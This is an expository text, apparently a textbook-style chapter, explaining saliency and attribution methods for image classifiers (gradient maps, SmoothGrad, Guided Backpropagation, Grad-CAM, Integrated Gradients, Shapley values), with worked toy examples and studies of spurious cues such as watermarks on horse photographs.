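# Saliency Maps and Generative Counterfactuals for Explaining Image Classifiers

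## What it means to explain an image classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Since about 2012 most classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are trained by adjusting millions of internal numbers to fit labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules that such a network ends up following, so its labels come without reasons. Explanation methods try to supply reasons. Saliency and attribution methods score the picture's pixels or regions by their importance to the decision, and usually display the scores as a coloured overlay called a saliency map or heatmap. Generative counterfactual methods use a second network, trained to produce realistic images, to alter the picture so that the classifier scores it differently. A person can then compare the altered picture with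 the original.

People want explanations of a classifier's decisions for different reasons. Developers need to find out why a classifier fails and how to fix it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) add in *Why Should I Trust You?* that people also need explanations to decide whether to act on a particular prediction and which of several models to deploy, even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network would like to see the finding in the scan. Scientists sometimes hope to learn something new, since a classifier that predicts well may have picked up a pattern that nobody has described. Anyone who plans to use a classifier outside the laboratory has reason to look for spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no proper bearing on it.

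The best-known spurious cue in this literature is a small text tag giving the source of a photograph, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network on this benchmark with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The paper then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the score among the pixels. The deep network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on the source tag in the lower left corner. Cutting the tag out considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's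 "horse" decision but hardly changed the deep network's output. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Accuracy figures could not have exposed this, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and carried the same tags. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to the dataset's automatic collection from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often bore a copyright watermark. Researchers call such a classifier a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse of around 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The heatmap raised the suspicion that the classifier relied on the tags, and a pair of edited images confirmed it.

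### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores a colour photograph as numbers, three for each pixel, giving the intensity of red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The usual function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

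ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, a stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum. Each pixel would then have a fixed weight for each class, the same for every image, and explaining the classifier would mean reading off the weights. With ReLUs, different units are active for different images, so the same pixel position can matter a lot in one photograph and not at all in another.

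Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small windows of weights across the whole picture. Each set of weights produces a feature map, a grid with one number for each position, high where the window's contents match a certain pattern and low elsewhere. Early maps respond to edges, and later ones combine the earlier ones to respond to larger structures. Later maps are also smaller. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a standard network with 6,963,081 adjustable parameters to read chest X-rays, and its last convolutional layer produced maps of only 7 by 7 cells. Each cell lines up with a patch of 32 by 32 input pixels, though its value depends on a wider area.

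From these last feature maps the network computes one score for each class. In a typical design it averages each map to a single number and forms a weighted sum:

z_c = w_c1·a_1 + w_c2·a_2 + … + b_c

Here a_k is the average of feature map k, w_ck is the weight of that map for class c, and b_c is a constant. The score z_c is the logit of class c, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

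p_c = exp(z_c) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

A logit of 4 for "cat" against 1 for "dog" gives a cat probability of about 95%. If the dog logit rises to 3 while the cat logit stays at 4, the cat probability drops to about 73%. An explanation of the probability therefore mixes evidence for one class with evidence for the others. Many methods explain the logit instead, including StylEx, the counterfactual method introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021).

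### The gradient with respect to a pixel

Many explanation methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast a score changes when one input number changes. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a pixel whose red value is 232. Raise that value to 233, leave everything else alone, and suppose that the score for "cat" falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in the score divided by the change in the pixel, here minus 0.1 percentage points per unit, approximates the gradient. In symbols, for a score f, an image x and a small step δ in pixel value i alone,

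∂f/∂x_i ≈ (f(x + δ·e_i) − f(x)) / δ

where e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Working through a 224 by 224 image this way would take 150,529 runs of the network, one for the original and one for each altered copy. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, delivers all the gradients in one forward run and one backward run. On the way back, the signal passes unchanged through every ReLU that was active in the forward run and stops at every ReLU whose input was negative.

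The gradient is exact for tiny changes to the input but may be badly wrong for large ones, such as removing the background of a photograph. An input can also matter when its gradient is zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives the example of a small network with a ReLU that outputs 0 for the given input but would output 2 for a neutral reference input. The gradient through that unit is zero, but the unit being off is part of the reason for the score.

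### Three questions about one decision

Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat every multiplication behind its decision, but a list of those multiplications would be far too long to read and would explain nothing to a person. An explanation has to be far simpler than the network, and Mucsányi and colleagues argue that it therefore cannot be perfectly faithful to the network. Every method leaves something out, and what it can acceptably omit depends on what the person wants to know.

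Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, asks whether a network that labels a photograph "cow" relied on the animal's body or on the grassland behind it. A person might ask this question in at least three ways.

One way to explain an image classifier's decision is to show where in the image the evidence lies. A saliency map does this by scoring each pixel or region for importance, so a viewer can see whether the high scores fall on the cow or on the grass. For many purposes a rough location is enough. For example, location alone made it obvious that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the source tag.

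Someone else may want to know how much each part of the image contributed. Attribution methods assign a number to each input feature, and the stricter ones require these numbers to add up to a set total. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for instance, requires the relevance of all pixels to sum to the classifier's output. If the cow logit were 6, such a method might assign 2 to the body, 3.5 to the grass and 0.5 to everything else.

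A contribution in this sense is different from a gradient. Suppose the score is 5a + b, with a = 0 and b = 1. The term 5a contributes nothing to this score and b contributes all of it, but a small increase in a would raise the score five times as much as the same increase in b. Either quantity could be called "importance". Mucsányi and colleagues point out that if black is stored as 0, a method that multiplies weight by value can never credit a black pixel, however much the score depended on its being black. Lapuschkin and colleagues hold that gradient methods do not, strictly speaking, explain the prediction at all, only how it varies nearby. That seems a little harsh, since people often want to know how a score varies. In practice, contributions and gradients are hard to tell apart because people draw both as heatmaps.

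The last way to explain a decision is to ask what would have to change for the classifier to decide otherwise. The answer is a counterfactual image, which looks realistic and stays close to the original but which the classifier scores differently, such as the same cow standing on sand. *Explaining in Style* phrases these explanations as "had the input been this, the output would have been that", and requires the difference between the two inputs to be easy to explain. In one of its examples, enlarging a cat's pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%.

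This last question may be the one people usually have in mind. Mucsányi and colleagues, drawing on Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, note that a person who asks why something happened mostly means why it happened instead of something else. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why it was not Michael who opened it, and each version needs a different answer. "Why did the classifier label this image a cow?" also leaves the alternative unstated. A counterfactual image shows the alternative. Attributions can also answer a contrastive question, without generating an image, if the method explains the difference between two classes' logits.

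### The classifier and the label

All three questions are about the classifier, not the animals in the images. The heatmap that highlighted the source tag in the horse photographs was a good explanation of the Fisher vector classifier, even though it showed nothing about what makes an animal a horse. A map that neatly outlines the horse when the classifier used the tag is more dangerous, because viewers will accept it as a good explanation. Mucsányi and colleagues separate the question "why does the model think it is the predicted object?" from the question "where is the object in the image?", and a map can do well on the second while failing the first. Such a map lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier computes, as opposed to what looks plausible.

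Explanations of a model are most easily confused with explanations of the world in science, where people care about the phenomenon itself. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) observes that researchers know their analyses describe only the model, yet often imply that the effects they find also hold in the world. That inference can be legitimate. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts splice sites in gene sequences, where an explanation showed which short motifs had been decisive and so gave biologists candidates to investigate. But the inference also requires assuming that the classifier has learned a real regularity rather than a quirk of the dataset, which the explanation doesn't establish.

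When features are correlated, attribution methods can disagree. Suppose that horses and tags often appear together and the classifier uses only the tag. One method gives the horse's shape no credit, because changing the shape would not change the score. Another gives it some credit, because images of horses in this dataset are more likely to contain a tag. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither method is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. For an audit, the first method is clearly better, because its attributions are true to the model and show that the classifier relies on the tag rather than the horse.

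### One decision and the general behaviour

Saliency maps, attributions and counterfactual images are local explanations: they explain one decision on one image. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves across images. For neural networks, the two can differ greatly. A classifier may rely mainly on the wheelhouse in one ship photograph and on the sails or the bow in another, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that averaging the heatmaps over many ships reveals only that ships tend to be in the middle of the picture.

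A single local explanation can be enough to show that a classifier relies on the wrong feature, as it did with the tag, but it is much weaker evidence that a classifier works properly. To study general behaviour, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heatmaps for all the horse images and grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm. They found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies, based on different features: horse and rider, a tag in portrait-format pictures, a tag in landscape-format pictures, and hurdles and other equestrian surroundings. They ran the same analysis on the deep network, whose horse heatmap had looked right, and found that it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the borders to make images square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. They had missed this when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. *Reproducibility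 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered hidden failures in models with high accuracy.

### A classifier with two pixels

With a real network it is hard to tell whether an odd explanation reflects an odd classifier or a faulty method, because nobody knows independently what the right explanation would be. A very small classifier removes that uncertainty. Let an image have two pixels, x1 and x2, each with a value from 0 to 1, and let the score be

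f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1)

The score is the sum of the two values, capped at 1. The image (0.3, 0.4) scores 0.7, and every image whose values sum to 1 or more scores exactly 1. A network with one ReLU can compute this score by setting h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and outputting 1 − h. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to illustrate saturation, in which a score has reached its ceiling and further evidence adds nothing. Something similar could well happen in a large classifier, where a second cat's eye may add little to the score of a photograph that already shows one clearly.

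The image to explain is (1, 1), with a score of 1. Later sections apply each method to it, and the answers differ.

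## Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

The simplest saliency map for a neural network is a picture of the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier that is only a weighted sum of pixel values, where the weights are explanation enough. Very close to a given image x0, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network's logit:

z_c(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂z_c/∂x at x0

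The gradient therefore plays the part of the weights for this one image. A colour picture has three gradients per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest, ignoring its sign:

M(pixel) = max over red, green, blue of |∂z_c/∂x(pixel, colour)|

A bright pixel on this map is one where a small change would move the class score a lot, in either direction. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to draw boxes around objects. They used a colour-segmentation algorithm to turn their maps into boxes. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, without any boxes.

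Ignoring the gradient's sign suits some data better than others. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain that a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, since brightening the ball would weaken the evidence for it, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. They got clearer maps from absolute values on ImageNet photographs, but on handwritten digits, which are always white, positive gradients are meaningful.

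### Saturation

The two-pixel classifier f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1) shows that pixels can be important to a score even when small changes in them don't affect it. At (0.3, 0.4), raising either pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, so the gradient is (1, 1). A network can compute f as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1), the ReLU's input is −1, so it passes no gradient back and the gradient is (0, 0). The gradient map is blank, although the score is 1 and would fall to 0 if both pixels were 0.

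The blank map is correct about sensitivity. No small change to the image affects the score, and even setting one pixel to 0 leaves the score at 1. But it would be wrong to conclude that both pixels are irrelevant.

Gradient times input is an attempt to get from sensitivity to contribution. It multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel:

attribution of x_i = x_i · ∂z_c/∂x_i

In a weighted sum, the gradient times the pixel value is exactly the amount that pixel i adds to the score. At (0.3, 0.4) this method gives 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to the score of 0.7. At (1, 1) it gives 0 and 0 because the gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients, explained in the next section, avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image.

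Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying by the input also makes the maps look sharper, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. With any method that multiplies by the pixel value, black pixels stored as 0 never show up in the map.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

Gradient maps of real photographs tend to be speckled, with bright dots gathered loosely around the object and others scattered elsewhere. Smilkov and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the map is right and the network really depends on scattered pixels. Another possibility is that the gradient is a poor measure of importance. They conjecture that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image, so its value at one exact image is partly an accident.

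ReLU networks make this plausible. As long as the same units stay on, the network is exactly a weighted sum, so its gradient is constant. When a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps. The two-pixel classifier has one such threshold. The input (0.5, 0.49) scores 0.99 and has gradient (1, 1), while (0.5, 0.51) scores 1 and has gradient (0, 0). A large network has a huge number of thresholds, and a slight change to an image can cross many of them. Smilkov and colleagues added noise to a photograph in small steps, ending with a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradients of a single pixel changed significantly, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

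Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages the gradient maps:

SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) · [M_c(x + ε_1) + … + M_c(x + ε_n)]

Each ε_j is a fresh set of Gaussian noise values with standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad thus shows which pixels the score is sensitive to on average across images near this one. A noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies changed the result little. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, SmoothGrad's local explanation is slightly less precise, since the plain gradient is as local as possible.

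The evidence that SmoothGrad is better is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, but they acknowledge that they had no ground truth to measure against. A cleaner map could mean that averaging has removed meaningless jitter, or that it has removed detail. Averaging also doesn't fix saturation. At (1, 1) in the two-pixel classifier, with 20% noise, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 falls below the cap, so the average gradient over 50 copies is almost always still (0, 0).

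*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, where the network has never seen data, and that these copies add extra noise. It estimates the proportion of this extra noise at up to 12.62%. The version that Mucsányi and colleagues teach keeps every copy within the range. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists two successors: NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both.

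### Negative values at a ReLU

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation produce cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find which input patterns excite a given feature map. The method keeps the activation of one unit, sets the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network backwards to the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is nearly the same as computing a gradient, with the only real difference at the ReLUs.

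The plain gradient lets the backward signal through a ReLU if the unit was on in the forward run. DeconvNet ignores the forward run and lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed, requires both. For a backward signal of 3 or −3, the rules give:

| Forward input to the ReLU | Backward signal | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
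|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues needed the new rule because DeconvNet failed on the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling layers. DeconvNet uses these layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window, to record where the strong responses were. Guided Backpropagation gets similar information from the pattern of active ReLUs, and its pictures were much sharper.

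Neither method computes a true gradient. Both show which parts of the image excited a unit through connections that raise its activation, and they discard every effect that works by lowering an activation, which can remove the whole explanation. In the two-pixel classifier at (0.3, 0.4), the pixels raise the score by weakening a hidden unit that lowers it. The backward signal at that unit is −1, so both methods block it and return (0, 0), while the plain gradient correctly returns (1, 1).

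The sharp pictures also depend little on the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed in *Grad-CAM* that the Guided Backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph of both animals were almost identical. They then took photographs containing objects of two categories, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which of the two the map depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53.33% with DeconvNet, while guessing would give 50%. Guided Backpropagation maps also change little when researchers randomise the network's weights, a test that a later section describes.

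### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM descends from class activation maps (CAM), a method by Zhou and colleagues for networks whose logits are weighted sums of feature-map averages. Because an average is itself a sum over positions, one can do the weighting first and the averaging last:

z_c = average over positions (i, j) of [w_c1·A_1(i, j) + w_c2·A_2(i, j) + …] + b_c

Here A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j). The expression in brackets is the class activation map, which gives each position a score. For this kind of network, the logit is the average of these scores plus the constant.

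Many networks have several layers between the feature maps and the logits. Using CAM on them requires replacing those layers and retraining. For VGG-16, a popular network of the time, this raised the top-1 classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Selvaraju and colleagues avoided the retraining by taking each feature map's weight from the gradient.

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two 2 × 2 feature maps, and backpropagation has computed the gradient of the class logit with respect to each cell.

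| Cell | A_1 | Gradient for A_1 | A_2 | Gradient for A_2 | Weighted sum | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |

Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map:

α_k = average over positions of ∂z_c/∂A_k(i, j)

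In the example α_1 = (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and α_2 = (0 − 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = −0.5. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps up, and sets negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM_c = ReLU(α_1·A_1 + α_2·A_2 + …)

For the top right cell, the sum is 0.5·2 − 0.5·1 = 0.5. Finally, the method enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, interpolating the values between cells. The result is a blob over the top left of the photograph, fading towards the right.

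Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative part of the map because they want only the features that raise the class score, and negative cells probably belong to other objects. Without this step, their maps located objects less well. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a map that highlights regions whose removal would make the classifier more confident in the class. They call these maps counterfactual explanations, although the method doesn't generate a new image. On the kind of network CAM requires, Grad-CAM's weights equal the network's own up to a constant factor, so the two methods produce the same map, up to scale, wherever it is positive.

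Grad-CAM can go wrong because it averages the gradients over each map. In the top right cell of the example, map 1 has a value of 2 and a gradient of 0, and map 2 has a value of 1 and a gradient of −1. Multiplying cell by cell gives 2·0 + 1·(−1) = −1, which is evidence against the class. Grad-CAM gives the cell +0.5 because the average for map 1 includes gradients of 1 from other cells. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies cell by cell and so keeps only the top left cell. Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to positions with positive gradients, which helps when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. Score-CAM uses no gradients and weights each feature map by the classifier's score for the image masked by that map.

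### How much a Grad-CAM map can show

The final feature maps of VGG-16 have 14 by 14 cells, so on a 224 by 224 photograph each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outline of the blob comes from interpolation and adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because later layers respond to more meaningful patterns, but the layers after it do not preserve position. An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but earlier layers produced less specific maps in their experiments. A coarse map can show that the classifier used the cat but not whether it used the stripes, the ears or the fur.

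To recover the detail, they multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. This combination, Guided Grad-CAM, raised the workers' accuracy in naming the depicted category from 44.44% to 61.23%. Grad-CAM only selects the region, so the fine lines still come from Guided Backpropagation and have the weaknesses described above.

On ImageNet localisation, Grad-CAM's boxes had a top-1 error of 56.51%, against 61.12% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues and 57.20% for CAM. CAM was slightly better on top-5 error. Finding the object is a weak test of an explanation, so Selvaraju and colleagues also covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the changes in class score with the maps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was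 more faithful than existing methods, which is true in relative terms, but 0.254 is a low correlation.

The Grad-CAM paper includes an adversarial test in which a photograph of a dog and a cat was altered so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "dog" and "cat" still found the animals, which the paper interprets as a sign of robustness. But a map for "cat" doesn't explain why the classifier chose "airliner". It shows only the location of the features that still contributed to the cat logit.

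Grad-CAM did help find a spurious cue. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 search-engine images for each. Its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and when the researchers counted the training images, they found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%. As with the source tag on the horse photographs, the maps suggested the problem and changing the data confirmed it.

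### Changing the gradient without changing the probabilities

The methods in this section usually take the gradient of a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that this gradient may have little to do with the classifier's decisions. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them leaves the probabilities as they were. The added amount may even vary from image to image. Let g be any function of the image, and add it to every logit:

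new z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x)

The factor exp(g(x)) appears in the softmax's numerator and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels, and the old and new networks give identical probabilities on every image. But the gradient of each logit has changed by ∂g/∂x, and since g is arbitrary, choosing it suitably can make the gradient map look like anything.

For example, let z_cat = 3·x1 and z_dog = x2. The gradient of the cat logit is (3, 0), so only the first pixel seems to matter for "cat". Adding g = 5·x2 to both logits gives z_cat = 3·x1 + 5·x2 and z_dog = 6·x2. The gradient of the cat logit is now (3, 5), so the second pixel looks more important than the first, though no probability has changed. The difference between the two logits is 3·x1 − x2 in both networks. This is a good reason to explain the difference, or the probability, when the question is why the classifier chose one class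 over another.

Switching to the probability or the training loss still leaves some problems. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. The gradient of the loss is also close to zero for very confident predictions, so small disturbances can outweigh it.

The two networks do compute different things internally, so giving them different explanations, as logit gradients do, is reasonable if the aim is to understand the computation. But most people who ask about a decision care about the decision, and for them two networks that always decide alike should get the same explanation. It is less clear how much this argument matters in practice, because ordinary training doesn't add such a g on purpose, and the gradients of ordinary networks usually do have a recognisable structure.

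Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain this structure. A logit can be read as the logarithm of a probability density over images, up to a constant, so its gradient points towards images more typical of the class. They hypothesized that gradient maps look sensible when this density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained one network to improve the resemblance, a second to worsen it, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured how well accuracy held up. It held up best for the first and third networks and worst for the second, which supports the hypothesis.

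The improved networks' gradients were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying the pixels that the ordinary network could do without. If another network's map explains a classifier better than its own, the map probably reflects the images as much as the classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend not using logit gradients for interpretation, or else using them only on networks trained in one of these two ways. Both kinds of training reduced accuracy, from 78.01% to 72.20% with the density training and to 76.60% with the gradient penalty.

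### Whether large gradients mark the pixels that matter

Gradient maps rest on the assumption that pixels with large gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with small ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested it directly. They trained a network, ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients, and built two new versions of the dataset. One kept only the top k% of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. They then trained a fresh network of the same design on each version. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in test accuracy:

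DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking would score 0 on average. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the score should be positive.

The score was positive for a simple network on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the gradients did no better than a random ranking for most values of k. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, where Shah and colleagues used the deeper ResNet networks, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40%, meaning the new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Three other convolutional designs scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points at k = 20%.

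The same designs scored about 15 points after adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberate alterations to its input images. The failure is therefore a property of ordinarily trained networks, not of gradients in general.

The test assumes that a network trained on the reduced images learns the same features as the original, which nobody can check on real photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore also built BlockMNIST, where the right answer is known. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a fixed pattern with no information. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern block almost never changed a prediction, so they relied on the digit. The gradient maps nevertheless highlighted both blocks.

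Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the maps highlighted only the digit. Adversarial training also removed the leakage. For a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, they proved that the gradient is equally large at every position that could hold the signal and zero everywhere else. Leakage on BlockMNIST also occurred with Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers patches of the image.

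Leakage makes sense because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the input. Drawing a few strokes of a digit in the empty block could well change the score, so the score is sensitive to that block. But a person looking at the map would wrongly conclude that the network had used the pattern there.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Gradient methods remain in use largely because they need little computation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls them a fundamental tool and recommends them for real-time applications and large datasets, since they typically need one forward and one backward pass. They require access to the network's weights, so they can't be used on classifiers available only through an online service. For ReLU networks without bias terms, and with a baseline of zero, gradient times input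 gives the same result as DeepLIFT's rescale rule and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

Researchers also use the older methods as baselines for new ones. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which develops an attribution method from game theory, compares several of them on the pointing game, a test that counts how often the brightest point of a map falls on the right object. The plain gradient scored 0.556, Integrated Gradients 0.635, DeepLIFT 0.727 and SmoothGrad 0.789. The test doesn't measure whether the classifier used the object.

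## Importance measured against a blank or masked image

Gradient times input gives both pixels of the image (1, 1) an attribution of zero, because it uses only the gradient at that image, where the score has already reached its cap. The methods in this section instead compare the image with a version of it that has something missing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that people assign blame this way, by imagining the outcome without the cause. For an image classifier, someone has to decide how to represent that absence. One common choice is a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image.

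### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts at the baseline and moves to the image in a straight line. With a black baseline, this is like turning up the brightness of the photograph from nothing to its normal level. The method averages the gradient over all the images along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the distance between its baseline value and its value in the image:

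IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α·(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the classifier's score, x is the image, x' is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

Suppose a two-pixel classifier f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1) is given the image (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Images on the straight line from baseline to image have the form (α, α) and score min(2α, 1). The gradient is (1, 1) for α below 0.5 and (0, 0) above it, so its average is (0.5, 0.5). Each pixel changes by 1 from baseline to image, so its attribution is also 0.5.

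The attributions sum to 1, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Integrated Gradients has this property, called completeness, for every network and baseline, because adding up the gradient along a path always recovers the total change. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. Completeness also puts attributions in the same unit as the classifier's score, so an attribution of 0.5 is half a point of that score, while a gradient of 0.5 can't be read this way.

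Sundararajan and colleagues had an unusual reason for building their method on formal requirements. When a map looks wrong, the fault could lie in the network, in the method or in the test, and they found no experiment that could reliably tell these apart. They therefore wrote down properties that any attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one feature and score differently, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail here when the score is saturated.
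- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness, as above.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the score, and they have equal values in the image and in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

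Integrated Gradients satisfies all six. Integrating along other paths from the baseline to the image satisfies all but symmetry. In the two-pixel example, suppose the path brightens pixel 1 completely before pixel 2. Pixel 1 would raise the score to 1 by itself, so the attributions would be (1, 0), which satisfies completeness but gives two interchangeable pixels different values. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always preserves symmetry.

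This is a good argument for the straight line over other paths, but a weaker one for Integrated Gradients over other methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to the same formula, which strengthens the case, but also that each proof fixes in advance the class of methods and the path it considers. If one allows averages over several paths, for instance, Shapley values satisfy the same axioms.

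### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To use them on a classifier, treat the features as the members and the score as the earnings. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in the score when it arrives. The result depends on the order. In the two-pixel image, whichever pixel comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all orders, here 0.5 for each pixel. In general,

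φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

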